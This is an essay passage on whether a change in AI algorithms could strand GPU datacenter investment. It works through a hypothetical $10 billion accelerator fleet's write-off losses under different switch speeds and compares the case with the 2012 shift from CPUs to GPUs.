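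Friedman warns in *What if We're Building too Much AI Infrastructure?* that if the technology underneath AI changes, "today's datacenter boom becomes tomorrow's stranded capital". He includes substations and transmission lines in that boom, but those are the parts most likely to keep their value, because any large computing center needs electricity, whatever its chips do. Buildings are less certain to keep theirs, since Meta abandoned some when it moved to GPUs.

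Most of the public worry is about better chips making the current ones obsolete, and AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) reports doubts about how soon that will happen. It could happen without any change of algorithm, and it would make a later change of algorithm cheaper, because the old chips would already have lost much of their value.

A future change might also add work for other processors without replacing the work done on GPUs. Dubach notes in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that the leading laboratories now connect their language models to tools such as Python interpreters, which run on CPUs. He also quotes Ilya Sutskever, who trained AlexNet with Krizhevsky and Hinton, as saying that the field needs to return to an "age of research". Neither point shows that GPUs are about to lose their role. A system that does part of its work on CPUs needs more CPUs, but it may need just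 as many GPUs.

### A $10 billion fleet

An example shows how much the speed of a switch matters. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of accelerators and spreads the cost evenly over six years, or $1.67 billion a year. After two years, when $6.67 billion is still on its books, a better algorithm appears that can't use these chips. The table assumes the chips have no resale value or other use.

| Time the switch takes | Loss if all the chips work until the end of the switch | Loss if the company retires them at an even rate during the switch |
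|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $5.0 billion | $5.8 billion |
| 3 years | $1.7 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 10 years | nothing | $1.3 billion |

A switch at an even rate is closer to what happened after 2012, when companies moved one kind of network at a time. Image networks took two or three years to move to GPUs, and Facebook's ranking models took eight to ten. At an even rate, a two-year switch would cost the company $5.0 billion, or three quarters of the remaining value, and a ten-year switch would cost a fifth of that value.

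The result also depends on how long the chips would have lasted anyway. If their real working life is three years, as some critics of the companies' accounts believe, the chips would be worth nothing by the third year even without a new algorithm, and the owner would have lost the money to ordinary aging.

When a new algorithm appears, a company that has expanded its fleet quickly has more to lose, because most of its chips are new. For example, two companies might each spend $10 billion on accelerators over six years. If the first spends the same amount every year, about $5.0 billion is still on its books at the end. If the second doubles its spending every year, it buys just over half its chips in the last year, and $7.7 billion is still on its books.

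A company loses even more if it keeps buying the old kind of chip during the switch. Suppose its spending has doubled each year and reaches $10 billion in the sixth year, when the new algorithm appears. If it stops buying old chips immediately and runs the ones it has for three more years, it then has about $5.6 billion left to write off. If it instead buys $10 billion of old chips in each of those three years, it has about $28 billion left to write off. A slow switch therefore protects only a company that sees the change coming and stops ordering old chips.

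In practice, it is hard for a company to stop buying current hardware. The first results for a new algorithm may be as ambiguous as those for A3C and SLIDE, and a company that stops too soon loses business to rivals that keep buying. Google and others have also signed contracts for years of future purchases.

### Where the analogy fails

The better chip was already on sale in 2012. Krizhevsky's group needed only two gaming cards to train its network. Sales to gamers had paid for the chip's design, factories were already mass-producing it, and programmers had had five years to learn to use it through CUDA. Any student who doubted the results could buy a card and check them.

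A neuromorphic or in-memory chip would have none of these advantages. Its makers would have to raise money for it before the algorithm had brought in any revenue, and the neural network chips of the 1990s ran into the same problem. Byrnes's forecast is closer to what happened in 2012, because his algorithm would run on gaming cards that people already own. An algorithm that suited ordinary CPUs would also be closer to the 2012 case.

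GPUs took years to win people over, even though they were cheap and available. In *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025), a researcher who had started a GPU computing center at Berkeley Lab recalls that GPUs seemed like a niche product for games and animation when he began testing them for scientific simulations in 2007. He says it took about seven years of small demonstrations to overcome the skepticism. By his account, the change began well before AlexNet, so measuring it from 2012 makes it look faster than it was.

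The people who moved to GPUs also knew exactly what they wanted the new chips to compute, and they could check the results against a CPU program, as Cireşan's group did. A new algorithm would come without such a check, so companies would have to test whether it worked on their own tasks and data before deciding what to buy.

Other differences could make the next switch faster. The move from CPUs to GPUs replaced general machines with specialized ones that needed new programming tools, power supplies and cooling. A move back to CPUs would reverse most of that, since programmers know them well and ordinary servers fit in almost any data center. Old software caused much of the delay after 2012, and AI tools can now do part of the rewriting. But *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* suggests that these tools may work best on the kinds of program companies already have, which would not include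 a new learning algorithm.

The makers of accelerators would adapt too. NVIDIA added tensor cores in 2017, once it was clear what deep learning needed, and it could redesign its chips again for a different kind of calculation. The new design would help later buyers, but it would give companies with older chips still on their books another reason to retire them.
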